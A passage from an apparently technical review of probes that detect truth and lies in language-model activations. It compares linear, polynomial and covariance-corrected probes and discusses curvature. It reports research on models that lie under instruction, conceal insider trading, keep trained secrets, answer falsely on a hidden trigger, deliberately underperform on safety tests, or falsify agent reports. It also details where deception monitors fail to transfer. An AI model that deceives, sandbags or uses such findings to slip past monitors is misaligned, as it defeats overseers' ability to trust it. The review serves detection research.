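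A flexible classifier can also learn a flat boundary, so when it does worse than a linear probe, the cause is usually that it has fitted noise. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) also found that flexible classifiers did worse, though it tested the detection of social bias rather than lies, with 300 examples in each of 72 settings. The median AUROC was 0.068 lower for a kernel classifier than for a linear probe, and 0.015 lower for a small neural network. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the kernel classifier did so in none.

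Cho and colleagues compared classifiers in a subspace chosen by partial least squares, which limits what their comparison can rule out. In the one-dimensional example with equal means, activation and label have zero covariance, so partial least squares would discard that dimension before a curved classifier could use it. The difference of means also works in the full activation space, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.91, which confirms that the means differ there, but the spread may also carry signal.

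### How far the result on answers extends

Cho and colleagues supplied the answers to their models, so the activations show how a model processes correct or incorrect text it did not write, and none of the answers is a lie by the model. When a model generates a falsehood on purpose, its activations may also represent other things, including its instructions and its reasons for lying.

Even among supplied answers, the flat boundary differed from dataset to dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). They scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, although linear probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08.

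Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets together and tested them on a fourth. This joint training raised the averages for five instruction-tuned models to between 0.73 and 0.91, while those for three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The averages cover SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER but exclude HaluEval, because they considered its format too different. Joint training therefore improved results on question collections that resemble one another, but the published average omits the hardest case, and a new kind of lie may be more like HaluEval than like SciQ.

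### Linear probes for deception

The best-known linear probes for deception come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how they are trained. The researcher presents the same factual sentence as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher then trains a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the sentence. Natarajan and colleagues' version leaves out the last five tokens, so for "The blue whale is the largest mammal" the regression cannot rely on whether the completed sentence is true.

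Trained this way on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much more realistic deception, including the insider-trading test and a model that deliberately underperforms on safety tests. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried difference-of-means probes and probes on sparse autoencoder features, and that logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated text. The probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later work found that such probes often react to fiction and role-play.

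A probe can also have a high AUROC and still be a poor detector. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent. If almost all of an agent's turns are honest, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than detections.

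### Seven kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues) tests whether detectors work across different kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies generated by four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently outputs when it is under no pressure to lie.

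| Dataset | What the model lies about |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Whether a statement is true, after an instruction to deceive |
| Convincing game | Itself, for example by claiming to be human |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject, when the user has harmful plans |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to such a question |
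| Insider trading | Its use of inside information |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep it secret |
| Soft trigger | Facts, after training to answer falsely when a certain cue appears |

The benchmark's linear probe was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests. Its balanced accuracy was near chance on most of the datasets. A language model given only the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because "I do not know the answer" looks the same whether or not it is true. On those denials, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12.

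Al Zami and colleagues show that this reversal depended on which layer the probe read. Their own version of the probe scored 0.109 at layer 20, but one trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936. Both probes have flat boundaries, so curvature cannot account for the difference. At the benchmark's threshold, the better probe still flagged none of the 139 lies. They also trained linear probes on Llama's activations for one dataset at a time. The average AUROC was 0.983 on held-out examples from the same dataset and 0.732 on the other datasets, with 6 of the 30 transfers below 0.5.

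### What a quadratic term adds

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, proposed a probe that starts flat and can bend by degrees. Their truncated polynomial classifier adds products of entries of the activation to the linear score. With products of two entries, the score is

score = w·h + hᵀWh + b

where W is a table with one weight for each pair of entries. The curve that separated the corners of the square earlier, x + y − 2xy − ½ = 0, has exactly this form. Its linear weights are (1, 1), b is −½, and W contributes the product −2xy. The best score for two bell curves with different covariances has this form too, so a quadratic term is the natural test for a signal in the spread.

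For an activation of 4,096 numbers, W would have almost 17 million entries. Oldfield and colleagues therefore write the quadratic term as

hᵀWh = λ₁(u₁·h)² + … + λ_R(u_R·h)²

With R = 64, this requires about 262,000 numbers. Each term measures how far an activation lies from zero along one direction u, regardless of sign. Training starts with the linear part, which is then held fixed while the quadratic part is trained to improve on it. Higher powers follow, up to the fifth. A monitoring system can compute the linear score first and add further terms only when that score is inconclusive.

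They tested the method on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless". The table gives the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial, fifth degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
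| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear one on every model, but by at most 1.4 points, although the gain in accuracy reached 10 percent on some categories of harmful prompt. So curvature helps a little here, when there is plenty of training data. All the probes scored 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set than on the validation data, which came from the same collection as the training data. That drop is much larger than the gain from a curved boundary. Recognizing a harmful request also differs from recognizing a lie, because the evidence is in the user's text.

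### Polynomial probes on lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, applied such probes to lies. They trained several kinds of probe on honest and deceptive examples in the style of Liars' Bench, plus fabrications from DolusChat, and tested them on four of the Liars' Bench datasets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their polynomial probe used only the quadratic term. Their two-dimensional probe followed Bürger and colleagues in first projecting activations onto a plane with one direction for truth and one for negation. Each cell below gives the AUROC at 20 and 66 percent of the model's depth.

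| Dataset | Logistic | Polynomial | Two-dimensional | Linear, trained within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.41, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.94, 0.95 |
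| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

The first three averages are near chance because they combine fairly good results on one kind of lie with strongly reversed results on another. The polynomial probe's results were reversed on the same lies as the linear probe's. Flipping the sign in advance would not solve this, because it would ruin the results on the convincing game.

The probes in the last column are also linear. Moustafa and colleagues added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after each reply, filled in the answer "No", and took the activation at the final token. They trained a logistic regression on half of a dataset's activations and tested it on the other half. A linear probe that read the same final token but was trained on outside examples averaged only 0.41, so the added question alone does not explain the success. Training on the right kind of lie raised the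 average to 0.93. Failed transfer therefore seems a much bigger problem than the shape of the boundary.

The 0.93 probably overstates how well a linear probe can recognize lying itself. Replies within a dataset can share cues that have nothing to do with lying, and similar questions may appear in both halves. Al Zami and colleagues found one such cue in the knowledge reports from Llama-3.3-70B, where 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, whereas most honest replies claim to know it. Checking only whether the reply contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. On replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence, their linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779. Some random directions do almost as well, with 2.5 percent scoring above 0.733.

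Moustafa and colleagues did not train a polynomial probe within each dataset, so they did not directly test whether a curved boundary would separate the lies better when the training data match the test data. On two of the four datasets, the linear probe left no room for improvement. A curved boundary could still help on harm-pressure choice, where the linear probe scored 0.75 and 0.82. On another model, Gemma-2-27B, the transferred polynomial probe beat the linear one by about 0.05 on average, mostly because it scored 0.54 on the knowledge reports while the linear probe scored 0.35, but both averages were still close to chance.

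*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports a similar result from a larger experiment, which trained small neural networks on the instructed lies in Liars' Bench. With the most data and access to the model's layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. Giving the networks 25 times as many weights raised the AUROC by 0.023 on instructed lies and 0.030 on other kinds. Training on more transcripts of instructed lies lowered the AUROC on other kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, perhaps because the networks learned more about that one kind of lie.

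Geometry suggests that curvature will help little here. As in the earlier example of tasks with truth directions at right angles, a shift in a direction absent from training changes neither a linear probe's output nor any of the quadratic terms (u·h)². A curved boundary can fit the known lies more closely, but its shape is arbitrary where there were no training examples.

*Telling FIBS* provides the main evidence that more complex probes help. It trained probes on up to 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and both more data and greater capacity improved the detection of hidden tasks carried out by coding agents. The most complex probe, a small transformer, reads all the tokens of the last exchange at six layers, while the linear probes read only one token at several layers. The transformer's advantage could therefore come from the extra information as much as from a curved boundary. The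 paper's training set is also far more varied than the others discussed here.

### Which flat boundary?

If a flat boundary is enough, the remaining problem is choosing the right one. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7 percent, the facts for 2.5 percent and the tokens for 0.6 percent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0 percent.

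These percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. The study compared only three layers, all in the middle or later part of Gemma. Al Zami and colleagues' jump from 0.109 to 0.936 shows that the layer can matter a great deal. The instructions varied much more widely, from "white lie" to "forgery", and some of the pairs Natarajan and colleagues wrote were controls that did not concern deception.

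Across ten datasets, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative gave 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK, a test in which models lie under pressure although they know the facts, where instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results. Instructions that did best on half of a dataset were also the best of 16 on the other half in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Linear probes trained on each dataset directly scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a curved boundary could improve detection very little on those nine.

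Role-play can also give a flat boundary. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference between the mean activations as a direction, without any examples from the benchmark. On Llama, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for linear probes trained on a single dataset. On Qwen2.5-72B it failed, scoring 0.453 against the probes' 0.559. The linear probe that passed all three stress tests by von Klinski and colleagues also separated facts from falsehoods best in 8,916 replies, half of them from models playing characters such as astrologers and medieval physicians. This again suggests that better training data helps more than a more complex probe.

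A probe can also transfer better if it uses only a small part of the activation space. When Cho and colleagues restricted a probe trained on TruthfulQA to five dimensions instead of Qwen2-7B's full 3,584, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied this effect for lies in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. They computed the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, then added directions from this set to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved detection of the other kinds. They used the other kinds only to choose directions, and fit the probe's weights on the role-play data alone.

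| Probe | Concealed insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen with the new lies | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new lies | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With only about 15 directions, the role-play probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the new lies. A probe limited to the directions with the largest weights in the original transferred no better than the full probe. The search that found the 15 useful directions needs labelled examples of the lies the probe is supposed to catch, which a monitor may not have. For the second row, Yoo and Skapars instead asked a language model to describe each direction from the role-play examples and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. For insider trading, this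 closed 78 percent of the gap to the search that used labelled examples, but it closed only 25 percent for deliberate underperformance, the kind of deception least like the training data.

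## Are activations curved, and does the curvature carry information about truth?

A flat boundary can separate true from false perfectly even when the activations lie on a curve, as in the half-circle example. We therefore can't tell from good linear probe results whether activations are curved. Even if they are, the curvature may be unrelated to truth.

### How to measure curvature

The most direct measure of curvature divides the distance between two points along a surface by the straight-line distance between them. On a straight line, this ratio is 1. The ends of a semicircle of radius r are πr apart along the arc and 2r apart in a straight line, so their ratio is π/2, or about 1.57. The result depends heavily on which pairs a researcher samples. Points a quarter-circle apart have a ratio of only 1.11, and the average over random pairs on the semicircle is 1.08. The ratio also cannot distinguish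 extrinsic from intrinsic curvature, since it exceeds 1 for a semicircle or a rolled sheet of paper, neither of which has intrinsic curvature.

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary near a given point. It can be estimated by counting how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, the points lie along a curve, and if it quadruples the number, they lie on a surface. Yin and colleagues applied this measure to the truthfulness of model outputs in 2024. However, it doesn't measure curvature, since a flat sheet and a sphere both have dimension two. The estimate is also unreliable. Noise raises it at short distances, and a few thousand activations are so sparse in a 4,096-dimensional space that even the nearest neighbours may be far away. Rescaling the coordinates also changes which points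 count as neighbours, which changes the estimate.

A third measure follows an activation from layer to layer and records how sharply its path turns. If v is the change per step and a is the change in v, the curvature is

κ = √(|a|²|v|² − (a·v)²) / |v|³

The curvature of a path is 0 if the path is straight and 1/r if it is a circle of radius r. It also depends on the coordinates. Stretching a circle of radius 1 to twice its width changes its curvature from a constant 1 to values between 0.25 and 2. A path can also curve in a flat space, as a winding road does on a plain.

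### A learned surface and curved steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the first of these measures to argue that activation space is not Euclidean. The activations came from examples of four behaviours, none of which concerns truth: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown).

Nobody knows the surface in advance, so they had to learn it. They trained several variational autoencoders, each a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an activation into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. In the learned metric, a small step in the code is roughly as long as the change it causes in the rebuilt activation. If J is the matrix of the decoder's rates of change at a given code, a small step s has length

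√(sᵀJᵀJs)

Raval and colleagues averaged this metric over the autoencoders, and the averaging lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree. For each behaviour, they computed the shortest paths between 500 random pairs and divided each path's length by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between behaviours.

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because the path length measures change in the rebuilt activations, while the straight-line distance is measured between the codes. Suppose a decoder multiplies every code by 3 and places the result on a flat sheet. Two codes at distance 1 then correspond to activations at distance 3, so the ratio is 3 with no curvature. If the decoder stretches only one axis of the code by 3, the ratio varies between 1 and 3 from pair to pair, and the sheet is still flat. Dividing by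 the straight-line distance between the rebuilt activations would fix this.

The steering experiments don't depend on the ratio. Raval and colleagues used polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which adds products of activation entries as extra coordinates and then finds the main directions of variation. A straight line in this enlarged space corresponds to a curve in the original one. They kept 20 directions, moved each activation along the difference between the class means, mapped the result approximately back to the original space, and restored the part of the activation that the 20 directions miss. The table shows by how many percentage points each method raised the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour.

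| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |

Curved steering worked better than straight steering in seven of eight cases, sometimes by a lot. The results for tone were mixed. On Llama, straight steering raised a judge's rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100 and curved steering raised it by 26.1. On Phi, straight steering raised it by 61 points and curved steering by 100.

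Curvature is one possible reason for the gains. Raval and colleagues tested the two methods on artificial data spread over spheres. The methods performed about equally on gently curved spheres, while straight steering pushed points far off the strongly curved ones. But they also found that real activations for corrigibility fall into clusters, each with its own best steering direction. A method that adapts to its starting point would do better on such data even if every cluster were flat.

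### Numbers on a curve

The clearest case of curvature comes from a number-prediction task. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, such as "533, 460, 689, 432". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that bell curve, so the model must have estimated the curve's mean and spread.

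Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the activations traced a smooth curve. The activations traced another curve when the mean was fixed and the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. When both vary, the activations form a surface that can't be reproduced by adding the two curves.

They then tried to move activations from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by going halfway along the straight line to 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions spread out much more than they should have. Moving along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. A straight line between two points on a curve can pass far from the curve itself. On a semicircle, for example, the midpoint of the line between the two ends is the centre of the circle, one radius away from every point on the arc.

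Linear probes still worked well on these curved data. A set of nine probes, one for each mean, identified the correct mean with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But no single direction worked across the whole range. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate when tested on pairs of progressively larger means.

The "beliefs" in the paper's title are numerical estimates. A sequence of random numbers is neither true nor false, and the model doesn't judge whether any statement is correct. Sarfati and colleagues limit their own conclusions to numerical settings. Their experiment is good evidence that activations can be curved and that the curve matters for steering, but not direct evidence about truth.

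### What geometric scores detect in false answers

Some detectors look for hallucinations by scoring the shape of a model's activations. Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or unfounded. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) tested three such scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The hidden score is the logarithm of the volume spanned by the activations of all tokens in a text, divided by the number of tokens. Matrix entropy measures how evenly those activations spread over different directions. The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

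The researchers wrote the answers themselves, for example "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". They then damaged them by changing the number, pairing the answer with an unrelated question, repeating the sentence with conflicting numbers, or cutting it short. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each kind of damage, at the layer that gave the best result.

| Damage and subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
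|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, dates in history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting words | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects together | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated answer, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Conflicting repetitions, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut short, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

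The scores detect irrelevance or incoherence much better than they detect factual errors. Some of the pattern may reflect text length. Repeating a sentence lengthens the text, cutting the text off shortens it, and each score responds to these two changes in opposite ways. Matrix entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, so longer texts can reach higher values.

The scores do poorly across all subjects together because they vary more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues largely removed this problem by changing each answer by 1, 2 or 5 in both directions and measuring how unusual the original score was among those of the altered versions. For slightly wrong numbers, this raised the AUROC of the hidden score across all subjects from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires knowing which token holds the answer and what the plausible alternatives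 are, so it is easier to apply to a multiplication problem than to a lie about a motive.

None of the three scores measures curvature. A flat cloud of points can have any volume, and its points can spread evenly or unevenly across directions. The result for multiplication shows that the arrangement of activations can depend on correctness, but it gives no reason to replace Euclidean distance with distance along a curved surface.

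### Basins in activation space

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose that a model hallucinates when its activations fall into a basin, a region from which a dynamical system always settles into the same final state. They define the basin as a ball containing all activations within a certain Euclidean distance of the average activation for uninformative prompts such as "Hello". Later layers supposedly pull nearby activations towards this average. The ball has a curved boundary but lies in ordinary flat space.

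The theory predicts that right and wrong answers separate clearly when a question has one correct answer, and overlap when a common misconception competes with the correct answer. Small models fit this prediction better than large ones. The table gives the AUROC of a detector based on distances to average activations.

| Model | HaluEval questions (one correct answer) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
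|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | 0.939 |

In the two larger models, the order is the reverse of the prediction. Even the best results may have little to do with knowledge. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B. The model can hardly have combined the facts so early, so the detector probably relied on wording or some other surface cue.

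In the same model, the activations for correct MuSiQue answers had ten times the variance of those for wrong ones. When two classes differ in spread, a curved boundary can separate them better than a flat one. But the simple detector was already perfect on MuSiQue, and on TruthfulQA, where there was room for improvement, the variances were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.16. Replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance changed the AUROC by less than 0.03 in 23 of 24 comparisons.

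Cherukuri and Varshney also moved activations of correct answers towards the average for hallucinations and found that a logistic classifier became more likely to label them as hallucinations. Any two separable clusters would produce that result, even without a basin.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) provides better evidence that basins exist. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues drew a circle through an activation, passed every point on it through several layers, and measured where the layers squeezed neighbouring points together and where they pulled them apart. Activations from real text lay in squeezed regions, separated by barriers where the layers pulled points apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance had no such barriers between them. Barrier height distinguished pairs of real activations from pairs of artificial ones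 with AUROCs between 0.938 and 0.996.

Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying with a request, and for English, Chinese and Greek. Pushing the activation of a single token into the refusal basin made Llama 3 8B refuse to explain why the sky is blue. They did not look for basins of true and false statements, which are also a harder case because researchers usually compare the same token, the full stop, after two nearly identical sentences. They expect the geometry to be more complicated for such similar activations, which may share a low-dimensional manifold. Even if true and false statements occupy separate basins, a flat boundary might still run between them.

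### Does a deceptive answer take a more curved path?

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, applies the third measure, the bending of a path across layers, to deception. In each prompt, a user asks whether an earlier recommendation by the assistant should have come with a disclosure. The assistant's scripted private thoughts range from honest to malicious. Manson generated 100 replies for each of five such scripts with two small models, Gemma3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and added up the length and bending of the activation's path:

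surface area = sum over steps of (step length + γ·κ)

Here γ is a fixed weight, and the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores defines lengths and angles. This matrix applies the same rescaling everywhere, so the space is flat even though the path through it bends.

Explanatory replies had a larger surface area than evasive ones. With the deceptive script, Llama's average surface area was 1,276 for replies of low transparency, 2,971 for medium and 2,396 for high, but the medium average comes from five replies and the high average from two. For Gemma's honest script, the difference became statistically significant (p = 0.048) only after Manson excluded all but the 63 replies on which all three judges agreed. Sixty of these had the same labels, so the comparison depends on the other three.

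The judges were language models rating how open a reply sounded, so their labels do not establish whether the model lied. Reply length could also explain the result, since explanations tend to be longer than evasions and Manson notes that the number of tokens may affect the total. Manson also argues that linear probes would probably miss deception that develops naturally in conversation, but did not test this by training one on these replies.

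### Would truth need a curve?

Curved activations can help a network represent a quantity with many values. If the activations for estimates from 300 to 700 lay along a straight line, any linear score would be highest at one end, never at 500. On an arc, each point scores highest along some direction. A yes-or-no property, by contrast, needs only two clusters, and a linear score can be higher for either one.

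A model may be more confident about some statements than others, and confidence is continuous. There is evidence that probes detect something like this confidence. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that studied cones) defines a "basin" as the set of all continuations that give the same answer, not as a region of activation space. The basin's mass is the total probability the model assigns to those continuations. Under the hypothesis, activations are ordered by this mass along a shared linear direction.

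To separate mass from correctness, they trained probes to recognize correct answers using only questions where the model preferred a wrong one. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, these probes chose correct answers less often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's text. They also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B using only pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. On new science questions, this probe chose the correct answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the baseline. A probe for correctness may therefore largely follow the model's preference among answers.

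This graded preference could curve the activations, but Yu and colleagues looked only for a linear order. The probe trained on wrong answers ranked 80 percent of new pairs correctly. Curvature or noise could explain some of the remaining errors.

A bend of this kind would do little harm to lie detection. Suppose statements lie along an arc ordered by the model's confidence, from those it is sure are false on the left, through uncertain ones at the top, to those it is sure are true on the right. If the arc covers no more than half a circle, horizontal position rises steadily along it, and a linear probe ranks every statement correctly. On a longer arc the ends curl back, so the probe would underestimate how sure the model is about statements near the ends, but it would still separate true statements from false ones.

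Context could cause more trouble if the surrounding text gradually turns the vector that points from false to true statements, so that the activations form a twisted strip. If the total turn is less than 180 degrees, a probe pointing towards the middle of the range still has the right sign everywhere, although it separates the classes only weakly near the ends. A larger turn could make every linear probe fail, but probes trained on several domains together succeed, which suggests that the turn is smaller or that another dimension helps separate the classes. Within a single dataset, Cho and colleagues found no advantage for nearest neighbours, a method that uses only short distances and can therefore follow a curved surface.

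A direct test would combine what these studies did separately. It would fit a surface to activations from statements with known truth values, in contexts that change gradually, and compare how accurately distance along that surface and a linear probe trained on the same examples classify statements as true or false. The true and false texts would need to match in length and subject, because differences in either could curve the surface even if truth had no effect on it.

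## Does correcting for the spread of activations make a better probe?

Statements differ in topic, length and wording as well as in truth, and any of these differences may change activations more than truth does. Euclidean distance weights every direction equally. The simplest alternative computes the metric from the covariance of the activations, so that a difference counts for less in directions where activations vary a lot. This metric is the same everywhere, so the space stays flat.

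### Distance in standard deviations

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates and that each is 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, on average, so the difference of means is δ = (1, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, so the covariance matrix is Σ = diag(100, 1). The gap between the class means is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation in the first coordinate and a full standard deviation in the second.

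Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, its standard deviation, and leaves the second alone. When coordinates are correlated, whitening multiplies each activation by the matrix Σ^(−1/2), which also removes the correlations. Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after this step, so the distance d between two activations a and b satisfies

d² = (a − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − b)

In the example, the class means are 1.41 apart in Euclidean distance and 1.005 apart in Mahalanobis distance. The first coordinate contributes half of the squared Euclidean distance but only 1 percent of the squared Mahalanobis distance.

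If each class follows a bell curve with this covariance, a linear probe with weights w has

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The numerator is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, and √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.

| Probe | Weights | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation of scores | AUROC |
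|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 2 | 10.05 | 0.56 |
| Corrected for covariance | (0.01, 1) | 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.76 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

The corrected weights are Σ⁻¹δ, which here means dividing each entry of δ by the variance of its coordinate. They are the optimal weights from the earlier formula for bell curves with equal covariance, so no curved boundary can do better here. All three boundaries in the table are straight lines. The correction turns the line by about 44 degrees, but the corrected probe does barely better than one that ignores the noisy coordinate.

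### Where a metric can enter a linear probe

As explained earlier, a fixed metric affects only which hyperplane a recipe picks and how similar two probes look. One recipe assigns each activation to the class with the nearer mean. With Euclidean distance, this is the difference-of-means probe. With Mahalanobis distance and class means μ₁ (true) and μ₀ (false),

d(h, μ₀)² − d(h, μ₁)² = 2(Σ⁻¹δ)·h + constant

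so the same rule gives the corrected probe.

Logistic regression without a penalty fits the probabilities of the labels and uses no distances. Marks and Tegmark prove that it still finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. Their proof first whitens the activations, which makes both classes round clouds. By symmetry, the best weights then point from one mean to the other, and undoing the whitening turns these weights into Σ⁻¹δ. With plenty of data, logistic regression therefore needs no separate correction for the spread of the activations.

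When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, the choice of metric does affect the probe. Many hyperplanes then separate the training data perfectly, and logistic regression converges to the one with the widest gap between the classes, measured in Euclidean distance.

Marks and Tegmark used the corrected form of their difference-of-means probe only when the training and test statements came from the same dataset. On other datasets they used the plain form, because Σ describes the unrelated variation in one dataset, and that variation may differ in another. If the two variances in the example were swapped in a new dataset, the corrected weights from the original dataset would have an AUROC of 0.53, slightly worse than the plain probe's 0.56.

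Correcting with the new dataset's covariance would restore the 0.76, as long as truth still shifted activations by (1, 1). This would not require labels, because pooling true and false statements adds variance only along δ, which changes the length of the corrected weights but not their direction. Someone monitoring a model could therefore estimate the covariance from its ordinary traffic, but could not estimate the direction in which truth shifts the activations this way.

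### What the correction gains on real answers

The most direct test on a truth dataset comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They recorded the activations of three models on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and computed

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

for many values of λ, where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a smaller one gives a stronger correction. The extra term was necessary because they estimated Σ from about 2,900 answers, fewer than the number of dimensions, and such a matrix has no inverse. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class.

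| Model | Best AUROC | λ with about the best AUROC | Steering effect at λ = τ, compared with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | τ | 25% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 64% |

The plain difference of means had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89 across these answers and a second task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. The correction therefore added at least 0.07 on TruthfulQA. Around the best settings, it also rotated the direction 63 to 76 degrees away from the difference of means (a cosine of 0.46 to 0.25). In Gemma, the difference of means contained a large component that helped neither to detect truth nor to steer, much like the first coordinate in the example.

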